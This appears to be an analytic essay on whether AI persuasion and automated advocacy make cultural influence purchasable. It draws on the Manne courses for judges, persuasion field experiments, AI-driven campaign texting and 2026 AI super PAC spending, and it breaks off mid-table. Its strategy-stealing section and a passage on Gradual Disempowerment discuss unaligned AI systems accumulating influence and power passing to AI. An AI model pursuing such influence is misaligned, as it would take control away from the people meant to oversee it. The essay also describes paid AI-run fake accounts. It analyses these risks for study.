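# Whether AI Persuasion and Automated Advocacy Make Cultural Influence Purchasable

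## Money, influence and the limits on turning one into the other

Cultural influence is power over what people believe, value and treat as normal. People with money have always been able to buy some of it. They advertise, commission artists, sponsor events and buy newspapers outright, and they hire lobbyists and give to campaigns to reach governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) lists all of these as ordinary channels from the economy into culture and the state. But nearly all of them depend on other people, who can refuse. A copywriter has to take the job, an editor has to run the piece, a professor has to lend their name, and a reader has to believe the result.

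Software now does a good part of the work of advocacy. "Automated advocacy" here means using software to talk to voters, draft lobbying papers, and write comments, letters and posts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Using a program doesn't require finding someone who agrees with the cause, and running a second copy costs little. This raises the question of whether money now buys influence more directly than it used to, and for whom.

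### Attention, opinion and legitimacy

"Influence" is too loose a word for that question, because it covers at least three different things that money might buy, and the terms for buying them differ greatly.

Of attention, opinion and legitimacy, attention is the simplest to buy, because there is an open market with listed prices for reaching people. Opinion has no such market. An advertiser can buy the slot before the evening news, but whether viewers change their minds depends on what they make of the advertisement. Legitimacy is the standing a position has because people believe it reflects what the public really thinks or comes from someone entitled to speak. It is hard to buy because the purchase can destroy it. A thousand letters to a regulator carry weight as long as the regulator believes a thousand people cared enough to write. Buyers therefore have to hide the payment, as in astroturfing,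 which is paid advocacy made to look like the spontaneous views of many independent people.

Convertibility is how readily money can be exchanged for any of these. It helps to treat it as a rate, the amount of influence that one more dollar brings. If I(m) is the influence a group gets by spending m dollars, the rate is the slope of I at m, not the average I(m)/m. If a campaign's first million dollars reaches most of a city and its second million reaches the same people again, the average may still be respectable, but the slope is almost zero. The rate also depends on how much rivals spend and on who is spending, since a tobacco company and a children's hospital get different returns from a health advertisement. Where a law, a custom or distrust stops the exchange, the slope is close to zero and money is non-convertible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer wrote of such barriers as blocked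 exchanges.

Money could buy influence "more directly" in two senses. Each additional dollar could buy more influence, or the buyer could need fewer people to agree along the way. The history of one group of American donors suggests that one can happen without the other.

### Economics for judges

In November 1976 nineteen federal judges met at a resort on Key Largo, Florida, for two and a half weeks of economics lessons. Henry Manne, who ran the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, hosted them. Law and economics is a school of thought that assesses legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives, and in the 1970s it leaned towards free markets and against regulation. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) gives the fullest account of how the courses worked. Butler once directed the centre and openly describes himself as Manne's friend and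 protégé, so his tone is warm, but the detail is useful.

Manne knew no federal judges when he began. He invited all those with life tenure, paid their expenses and hoped twenty-five would come. From the second course on, he had more applicants than places. Judges could bring their families to the beach hotel, but they had classes and long reading lists. At weekday meals, Manne spread the instructors across the tables so that the conversation kept coming back to economics.

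The money for the courses came from businesses and foundations. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2024; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, February 2026), the main statistical study of the courses, quotes Manne's recollection of writing to eleven major corporations, stressing antitrust law, and asking each for $10,000. He recalled that ten paid within a few weeks and the eleventh a few weeks later. In 1980 the *Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors and remarked that they nearly always had a case before some federal judge.

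None of them bought a ruling. What they paid for was hotel rooms, textbooks and teaching, and for that to turn into influence a surprising number of people had to go along. Economists of the first rank had to come and teach. Milton Friedman did, and so did Paul Samuelson, who told the judges that he was there for ideological balance. Universities had to house the centre. The judges had to give up two weeks. And the judiciary's own ethics committee had to allow it, which it did in August 1980: a paid course was a gift, and judges could accept it if they disclosed it and if the sponsor had no related litigation under way or likely. In discussions with the committee's chairman, Manne undertook to meet the judges' direct costs only from foundations unconnected with corporations, and to put corporate money towards overheads and other courses. (How much this separated is open to doubt, since a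 corporate dollar spent on overheads frees another dollar for the hotel.)

Manne also gave up much of his control. He gave places to whoever applied first, so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting judges whom particular donors wanted. Instructors mostly taught price theory and left the judges to work out what it meant for the law. The teaching was still slanted. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne confined the liberal economists to topics where they could do little harm. But the judges were not easily fooled. Robert Carter, a New York judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the teachers had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still came back for two more courses, and said afterwards that he had learned to measure the cost of a social good against the gain.

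By 1990, fourteen years after Key Largo, about forty per cent of sitting federal judges had taken the basic course.

To measure the course's effect on judges, Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after attending with those of judges on the same court in the same year who attended at another time. They left out judges who never attended, because their decisions were already following a different trend. Courts assign most cases more or less at random, so a change in a judge's record is unlikely to come from a change in the cases. The course was also full for years, so when each judge attended depended partly on the queue.

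Appeal court judges wrote more like economists after taking the course. The shift was about a third of a standard deviation in the first years, and about half a standard deviation among judges who attended before 1987, but it disappeared in the long run. The judges also became roughly 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal labour and environmental agencies, and this effect did not fade. Trial court judges, for whom the data begin only in 1992, became about 6 percentage points more likely to send defendants to prison.

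The evidence that the teaching led judges to vote against regulators is the weakest, because in most versions of the estimate their voting was already changing in the three years before they attended. That trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have signed up because they were changing their minds anyway. They also estimate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative appeal rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. They deliberately used their smallest estimate of the effect, but it has a standard error of 7 points. It is therefore compatible with no effect, and the tenth is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a finding.

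It is also unclear whether the donors got what they paid for. Manne had used antitrust to sell the course to corporations, but the evidence is thinnest there, with about a hundred usable cases and mostly null results. Meanwhile, prison sentences rose even though the course barely covered criminal law. Ash and colleagues leave open whether the donors earned a return, so even in this case nobody knows how much influence the money bought. But the return may well have been high. Corporate gifts of $10,000 are small beside the cost of a rule that binds a whole industry, and judges' opinions bind later courts for decades. The route was slow because many people had to agree, but it could still have been good value for the donors.

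### The strategy-stealing argument

Nothing obvious stopped trade unions or environmental groups from running their own two-week seaside courses for judges, with their own reading lists. Yet Judge Paul Michel, who attended Manne's course, wrote in 1999 that nobody had done anything comparable before or since. Whether rivals can copy a successful way of gaining influence matters a great deal. The most general treatment of that question comes from people worried about what happens if some powerful AI systems pursue aims that humans do not share.

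The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and a rule then assigns each player a non-negative share of a prize, with the shares adding up to one. The game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

Suppose there are a hundred players of equal size, ninety-nine groups of humans and one AI, and the AI finds an excellent strategy. Each human group copies the strategy, making its own independent random choices if the strategy calls for them. The players are now indistinguishable, so each must expect the same share. Since the shares add up to one, the AI expects a hundredth, no more than its size alone would give it, and the humans together expect ninety-nine hundredths.

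Taylor's theorem is the general version. A coalition with at least k/(k+1) of the players, for a whole number k, can secure at least k/(k+1) of the prize in expectation by splitting into k groups that each copy the opponent's policy. The humans don't have to be better coordinated than the AI, since each group acts alone. They need to know the AI's policy, but not which resources will turn out to be valuable, since copying the policy carries over whatever the AI has worked out.

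The guaranteed share rises in steps, so a coalition with sixty per cent of the players can be sure of only half the prize, and a minority is guaranteed nothing. Taylor shows this with a game in which the players who choose the most popular action split the whole prize. A majority can agree on one action picked at random from a very long list. The other players will almost never guess it, so a coalition with a tenth of the players can expect to win almost nothing.

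Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, turned the theorem into a claim about the actual world. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where one player takes over another's winning strategy. Christiano explained in the comments that he meant it as a premise for argument. Wei Dai, his most persistent critic there, thought it was a goal, a condition that people might try to bring about.

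Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run. An AI with one fixed aim can put all its resources into that aim today. Humans who copied its every move would end up serving the AI's aim, so they have to copy only how it gathers power and leave open what the power is for. In the same discussion, Christiano contrasted an instruction to start a car company with the broader "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

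This is why he expects copying to work best for resources such as money. A good way of earning a return works for anyone with the capital, whatever they plan to do with the proceeds, and the proceeds can be saved for later. Copying works less well for manoeuvres that gather no resources. A group that persuades a legislature to pass a particular law, or ruins a rival's reputation, gets what it wanted but gains no resource it could put to another use, and a second group with different aims may have no equivalent manoeuvre available.

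Taylor saw a related difficulty. In the theorem, an action is the same whoever takes it, whereas in life what works depends on the person's situation. An imitator therefore has to copy a way of turning one's own situation into resources, and Taylor admitted that it is not obvious how to infer that from someone else's behaviour. For cultural influence, this problem seems to deserve more concern than it gets. A bishop's letter moves a congregation because a bishop wrote it, so a hedge fund that copied the letter word for word would not gain the bishop's influence.

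Other critics challenged the requirement that shares add up to a fixed total. The comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that outside such games, a threat to destroy value can benefit whoever makes it, and that some goals attract influence more easily than others, for instance because they are simpler to coordinate around. Wei Dai gives a small example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Player A values winning at 3 and a win for B at 2; player B values only its own win, at 3; and both value mutual ruin at 0. Each in turn may press a button that gives the presser a 60 per cent chance of winning and ruins both otherwise. If neither presses, each has an even chance of winning. B will press if it gets the chance, because 0.6 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 3. A moves first and can foresee this. Pressing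 is worth 1.8 to A, waiting for B to press is worth 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B takes everything because it cares less about ruin.

Among the goods that money might buy, attention is nearly fixed in total because there are only so many hours in a day, so one party's gain is roughly another's loss. The total amount of legitimacy, however, can shrink. If enough of the letters to a regulator are fake, the regulator may stop reading letters, and then everyone loses, including the people who wrote their own.

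### What an equal share of money is worth

Christiano considered an AI competing on its own behalf, but the reasoning applies equally to a rich person or a company that employs one. If two groups have the same amount of money and can buy everything that decides the contest between them at the same prices, each can copy the other and they should end up about level. But a good part of cultural influence has not been for sale. It came from members, reputation, office, or long acquaintance with an audience, so equal money never guaranteed equal influence, and a poor church could draw a large crowd when a rich newcomer could not.

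AI may make influence follow money more closely or less closely. If computing power can replace the people whose consent used to be necessary, any group with the funds can copy any other group's campaign, and influence will follow money more closely. That would bring the world nearer to Christiano's assumption. It may not be welcome, since people whose influence did not rest on money would lose an advantage, and Taylor's theorem offers no reassurance to small players. But the strongest systems may not be available to every buyer on the same terms, or may favour some messages over others, in which case equal money would buy less equal influence than before. Christiano lists persuasion among the ways the assumption could fail.

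Views on this fall into roughly four camps. Some hold that AI lets money buy influence more directly, so that contests once settled by motivation and skill come to depend on access to the most powerful systems, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn. Others think that attention and trust remain the limit. They can point to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), whose finding depends on someone first getting people to engage with the AI. A more hopeful camp expects cheap persuasion to help those with little money most, because they could never afford copywriters and lobbyists. And some believe that power will pass to the companies that own the models and the platforms, rather than to the people who buy influence. These are often the same companies. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most of the largest social media sites already belong to firms with heavy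 investments in frontier AI.

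## The view that AI lets money buy influence more directly

By January 2012 Barack Obama's re-election campaign had enough volunteers to make nearly a million phone calls a week. Staff could write the script, but they depended on volunteers who gave their evenings because they wanted Obama to win. A campaign without such people would have had to hire a call centre, whose workers might not have cared who won or might have preferred the other side.

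On this view, people's willingness to do the work of persuasion and advocacy was itself a source of power. Groups could hire some people to do it, usually at a high price. If software can do the same work for anyone who pays, a group's influence depends much less on having committed or gifted people and more on how much money it has.

### What conviction was worth

The economists Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong tried to measure the value of conviction during that same election. They randomly assigned people to work for either the Obama or the Romney campaign, so that some worked for the candidate they favoured and others for his opponent, as IZA's *How to motivate workers?* (2013) describes. In *Motivating Agents* (2016) they report that belief in the cause strongly motivated workers, especially compared with those assigned to the candidate they opposed. Paying by results also raised effort,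 though mostly among workers assigned to the candidate they opposed. Money could therefore make up for missing conviction, but the buyer had to pay extra.

It is hard to say how much extra work an admired political cause gets for each dollar. Columbia Business School describes a study of ordinary employment in which the researcher Burbano found that people asked for 44 per cent less pay for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility. If the same discount applied to advocacy, an admired cause would get about 1.8 times as much work for each dollar (1 ÷ 0.56). Burbano also found that the better workers were willing to give up the premium they would otherwise have asked for, so the admired employer gained in quality as well.

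Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the general argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on what happens when AI can do most paid work. They argue that rich people find it surprisingly hard to turn money into talent. Talent is rare, and a patron who can't write well will struggle to tell which speechwriter is good. The most gifted people also tend to be the hardest to buy, because they are attached to their own projects. Drago and Laine think AI removes all of these obstacles: "AIs exist specifically so that they can be trivially bought out". Once one copy of a model has proved good at a job, anyone can rent another, and it has no project of its own.

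They add in brackets that this holds only within the bounds of the AI's training. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but a buyer then has to satisfy only one company's policy, whereas a campaign once needed thousands of people who each decided whether to help in good conscience. If the policy allows the work, a tobacco company and a children's hospital pay the same price for it, so the hospital no longer benefits from having admirers who would work for it for less.

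Talent has also been one of the few ways for people without money to gain great cultural influence. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the examples of Henry George, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, whose influence came from worldviews they developed and spread. Drago and Laine suspect that such worldviews were powerful partly because genius was rare, and that none will stand out in a flood of ideologies written by AI. This seems right, but it is awkward for their side of the argument, because an ideology that a billionaire commissions won't stand out either.

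### Advocacy for a monthly fee

Campaigns can already buy a rough substitute for volunteers. In July 2026 NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* described platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold personal text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Aaron Sheeks, who runs a platform called Akillion, offers campaigns "a trained AI employee" that can answer questions on police reform, education or taxes. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Sheeks presents this as a way to let voters be heard. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns do use the technology to hear from more voters than before, and only sometimes to persuade them. Some people in the political texting business doubt that AI will fix texting, which they consider a limited and annoying tool.

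404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025) reports that Doublespeed, a start-up whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lets clients run thousands of social media accounts, in breach of every major platform's rules. AI creates the accounts and the posts, and a person does the last 5 per cent as "touch up". Futurism's *Spam as Service* reports that clients pay between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, so a year of the most expensive plan costs $90,000, about as much as employing one person. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder, has said the original purpose was to replace human creators with AI, mostly for marketing. The company says it doesn't support political efforts, according to a 2025 summary of the 404 Media article.

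This evidence shows that companies now sell work that causes once had to recruit people to do, though it doesn't show that the bots change anyone's mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. If AI could only outdo amateurs, they argue, a rich organisation would use it alongside its professionals. Because it outdid the professionals too, the organisation could use AI to "substitute for, rather than merely supplement," the persuaders it employs for text campaigns. They worry that in practice the best systems may go to large companies, political campaigns and states, so that influence consolidates among those who already have the most resources. These organisations already spend heavily on public opinion, with modest effects per message, so any gain in effectiveness would apply across a large existing budget.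 Hackenburg and colleagues present consolidation as one possible outcome and also consider the opposite. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) starts from a similar premise, that elites once had only blunt and slow tools for shaping opinion and that AI makes the work cheap.

Replacing people with AI also changes who has a say inside an organisation. A group that depends on ten thousand volunteers to make calls can lose them if its leaders move too far from what the volunteers believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a parallel argument about states, where soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and governments that rely on oil revenue rather than taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens. An advocacy group that relies on a few large donations and a software subscription is in much the same position as those governments, since only its donors can threaten to leave.

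When skilled people refused to work for causes they disliked, they protected whatever they happened to like, which was not necessarily what helped the poor. American journalists, academics and artists, for example, lean to the left of the average voter, so populist causes have often been short of good writers, however much their supporters could pay. AI would ease that shortage, and some of the influence that skilled people lose will be influence they held out of proportion to their numbers.

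### Culture without human carriers

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from campaigns to culture as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues follow research on cultural evolution in treating beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to hold it, repeat it and teach it to their children. Ideas that helped their holders, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, tended to spread because the communities that had them did well. Harmful ideas spread too, but the damage was limited because a community that collapsed could no longer pass anything on. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a very imperfect safeguard.

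Even after the printing press and the camera, culture still depended on people to create it and take it in, which limited the ideas that could spread. AI could take over every step. It can write a message, choose the most effective version and deliver it. It also increasingly stands in for the audience by summarising the news or recommending what to watch. An idea could then spread without benefiting the people who hold it, and conceivably without many people holding it. AI could also produce and test new variants faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took years to grow wary of spam email, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will have as long to adapt to cleverer propaganda.

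If ideas no longer need believers to spread them, their reach will depend more on how much computing power a sponsor can buy. Kulveit and colleagues come close to making this argument. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. That campaign needed advertising men, lobbyists and scientists who would cast doubt on the link with cancer, and some of them eventually disclosed what they knew. Kulveit and colleagues expect ever stronger incentives to use influence in one part of society to gain it in another, which in this report's terms is a prediction that convertibility will rise. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI can spend some of the profit on making voters and legislators comfortable with the change, and so earn more.

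The evidence for this view is thin. The best case in the paper is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. So a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. But nobody paid for Sydney to spread, and AI companies now adjust their products to keep it out.

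Kulveit and colleagues also worry less about the rich gaining power than about people in general losing it. They think the debate has concentrated on a small group of humans gaining power, and that much of that power may pass to the AI systems themselves. They cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone could accept that money will buy more influence over the next ten years and still doubt that today's rich will hold the money by then.

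### Kokotajlo's early version

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools*, an earlier statement of the view, puts more weight on unequal access. He wrote it in 2020, when GPT-3 was new, for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. The tools he considered included software that analyses audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, "coaches" that follow a conversation and tell the user what to say next, and drugs that make people suggestible. He argued that if every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but "realistically the tools will be unevenly distributed". Large ideologies have more money and data to build better tools, and the tools improve with use. He expected this to lead to fewer and stronger ideologies.

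Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected progress to be gradual and slow. He thought the world might see "some halfway-decent chatbots" before AI reached human level, and that chatbots too stupid to talk to people directly might still be useful as coaches. The technology has clearly exceeded that guess. His claim about unequal access is harder to judge, because anyone with a credit card can buy access to many of the best models. But large organisations, unlike small ones, have the budget to run them on millions of conversations and the data to learn which messages work.

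### Volunteers against money

An example shows how a group can lose influence without losing any money or volunteers. Suppose two groups take opposite sides on a question. Group V has 1 unit of money and 3 units of volunteer effort. Group M has 4 units of money and no volunteers. Let k be the units of effort that one unit of money buys. V's total effort is then k + 3 and M's is 4k. If influence is shared in proportion to effort, V's share is (k + 3) / (5k + 3).

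AI enters the example by raising k. The values below are only illustrations.

| k | V's effort | M's effort | V's share of influence | Money V would need to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 38% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 33% | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 40 | 25% | 3.7 |

As k grows, V's share falls towards 20 per cent, which is its share of the money. V still has its unit of money and all its volunteers, who work as hard as before. Its share falls only because M can match the volunteers' work with less money, needing 3 units when k is 1 and 0.3 when k is 10.

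V's share can fall by thirty points in all, and half of that loss has occurred by the time k reaches 2.6. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and others for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. That objection may be a good one against forecasts of human disempowerment, but it is much weaker against the claim that V loses influence, because V would lose a good part of its influence even if the technology improved modestly and then stopped improving altogether.

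In Kokotajlo's story, the larger group also gets the better tools, so V's share falls further than in the table. Suppose each unit of M's money buys 3 units of effort, while each unit of V's still buys only 1. V then has 4 units of effort against 12, and its share drops to 25 per cent instead of 33. *The Intelligence Curse* raises the same possibility for election campaigns: AI may lower the cost of running for office, but large campaigns gain if the models that small campaigns can't afford are much better than the cheap ones.

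The table assumes that both groups get equally good service at the same price. People who expect power to pass to the owners of models and platforms dispute this, because an owner that prefers one group can give the two groups different values of k.

The table also assumes that volunteers gain nothing from AI, an obvious assumption to challenge for those who expect cheap persuasion to help people with little money. Volunteers can use AI themselves instead of competing with it, for example to research and draft a hundred letters in an evening. If AI multiplies what each volunteer can do by a factor v, V's share depends only on the ratio of k to v. When k and v rise at the same rate, V keeps its 50 per cent however good the technology becomes.

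The calculation also assumes that effort adds up, so that the thousandth message has as much effect as the first. People who think attention is the real limit reject this assumption because voters stop reading long before campaigns stop sending. One way to allow for this is to share influence in proportion to the square root of effort. V's share is then 41 per cent at k = 3 and never falls below a third. Diminishing returns of this kind reduce V's loss but do not reverse it. V would avoid a loss only if extra effort had no effect at all.

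Finally, the formula gives the same weight to a letter from a neighbour and an automated one. Those who stress trust think audiences care who is speaking, and the result is quite sensitive to whether they do. If listeners gave paid AI messages half the weight they give to volunteers' messages, a k of 2 would have the same effect as a k of 1, and V would return to 50 per cent.

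## The view that attention and trust remain the limit

A campaign that replaces its volunteers with software still needs voters to take in its message and believe it. The political scientist John Zaller called these two steps receiving and accepting, and built an influential account of public opinion on them in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who ignore politics seldom receive a campaign's message, while those who follow it closely receive plenty but mostly have settled views and reject messages that conflict with them.

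The total effect of a message is therefore roughly the share of people who receive it, multiplied by the average change among those who do. Sceptics point out that most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, which sets the first number to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to find out what it is outside the laboratory. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to chat with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. For the same total effect, the chatbot would have to move each of those 73 about 113 times as much as a video moved each viewer, if all 8,253 had watched the video. (Chen and colleagues still put the cost per persuaded voter somewhat lower for the chatbot than for advertising, but doubt that campaigns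 could find enough people willing to chat.)

On this view, once AI lets every group produce good arguments for almost nothing, a good argument gives no group much of an advantage, and groups compete for airtime and for the support of people the audience already trusts. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued similarly in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Because the internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads, they argued, a larger supply should make little difference. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) applied similar scepticism to elections.

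Someone can doubt AI's power to persuade and still believe that money buys influence. Attention is for sale, and if attention is what limits influence, the highest bidder gets the most of it with or without AI. Only the second step, in which people decide whether to believe a message, offers real protection against rich buyers, because nobody can pay a voter to believe something. How much influence money can buy therefore depends largely on how often people accept the messages it puts in front of them.

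### What advertising and canvassing achieved before AI

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran an unusually large and varied test of political advertising during the 2016 presidential campaign. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) describes their 59 experiments on 34,000 people, over 29 weeks between March and November. Each week the polling company YouGov supplied a representative sample of one or two thousand Americans. The researchers picked 49 prominent new advertisements over the campaign and randomly assigned people to watch one or two of them or a car insurance advertisement. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

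A small average could hide large effects on particular people, and many theories of persuasion predict exactly that. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of it. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded much alike, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Some weekly results looked dramatic, ranging from nearly half a point in the wrong direction to 0.43 in the right one. But samples of this size produce about that much variation by chance. (The second figure comes from a later list of corrections, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which leaves the averages alone.)

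This matters for AI because a program that writes a thousand versions of an advertisement is useful only if some versions are much better than others. For voting intentions, the estimated standard deviation between experiments was 2 percentage points, so an advertisement one standard deviation above the average would win nearly 3 points, about four times the typical effect. But the data can't show whether that variation is real or noise, so the evidence on this point is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests.

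Coppock and colleagues asked people to watch, so they tested acceptance alone. Field experiments test both steps, because campaigns have to find real voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments and added nine of their own with a national canvassing organisation. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they think the literature allows is one in 175. They had less evidence on online advertising. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a randomised test of digital advertisements that were seen more than a million times, and also found only a small effect on the Democratic vote.

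The first step, receiving the message, is unlikely to have failed in Kalla and Broockman's own experiments. Canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about whichever issue each voter had just named as most important, so the voters must have heard the message. These voters were not weary of canvassers either, since the great majority had no other such visit. Kalla and Broockman think that by the autumn voters have heard as much as they care to remember, and that nearly all of them decide by party label.

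Persuasion is easier where there is no party label. Contact moved the vote by about 3 points in campaigns on ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy. Kalla and Broockman also report effects in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, although the margin of error for their pooled estimate of 4.5 points includes zero. Contact many months before a general election often worked at first, but the effect had faded by election day.

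They also found that a campaign can learn which voters to approach. The canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the year to find which kinds of voter responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017).

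These exceptions make it much harder to extend the sceptical case from elections to cultural influence in general. Few people have a party label to guide them on a new food additive or an obscure regulation, so such questions resemble ballot measures more than presidential races. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems also persuaded people about policies, where opinions are easier to change, rather than about candidates. AI may therefore be very good at changing minds about policy and still fail to move votes in a general election.

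### Why donors spend so little

If money bought political influence at a good price, people with money would presumably buy more of it. In 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spent so little when the government decisions at stake were worth hundreds of billions.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, showed that political contributions were still small relative to the value of the policies at stake, despite three decades of rising campaign costs. In 2000 defence companies and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. An earlier study of sugar subsidies implied that contributions of $192,000 had secured more than $5 billion for the industry over five years. Returns that high should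 have attracted much more money. Yet only 4 per cent of contributions from political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies and unions support candidates, came close to the legal maximum, and 40 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption. About 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each, and they seem very unlikely to have been calculating a return. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that only one in four previous studies supported the popular idea that contributions buy legislators' votes.

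Low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it shows only that companies don't expect another dollar to bring much, and they could be wrong. The courses for judges cost their donors very little and may have been a bargain, yet nobody copied them. Contributing to candidates is also only one way a company can spend money on politics. In 2000, PACs spent $20 million on their own campaigns for or against candidates. In 2026, the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on such campaigns.

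### The AI industry's super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. In the 2026 midterm elections, super PACs linked to the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks supplied the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. These groups used advertising and other established methods, so their record is evidence about money in politics but not about how well AI persuades.

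Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The two networks had already opposed each other in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

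A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already expected to win. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) divides Fairshake's races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It had spread small sums over safe seats, which also rewards friendly politicians. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

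The losses are also a poor measure of the money's effect. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), an early count covering both industries, found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. But super PACs send their largest sums to candidates in trouble. If $5 million raises a candidate from 44 to 48 per cent of the vote, the money has had a large effect, but the race still counts as a loss. It was also a bad year for most of the candidates the industries backed. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes voters' anger about data centres as a factor in key races. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

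Nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the money, because the spending wasn't randomly assigned as it would be in a field experiment. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him returning, and he won. Judging the money's effect by who won would lead to opposite conclusions in the two races, and neither would be reliable.

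Super PACs may also gain influence without persuading voters. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its spending. A legislator who drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target is responding directly to money, whether or not the advertisements would have swayed voters. Zaller's two steps do not limit this influence, though a series of expensive defeats probably does.

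### What people think of campaigns that use AI

Trust might protect voters better than inattention does, if people hold the use of AI against a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this on 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The study randomly varied whether the described campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the conversation would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

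The table gives the average change on a seven-point scale that each feature caused.

| Judgement | Persuading rather than informing, US | UK | AI rather than human, US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
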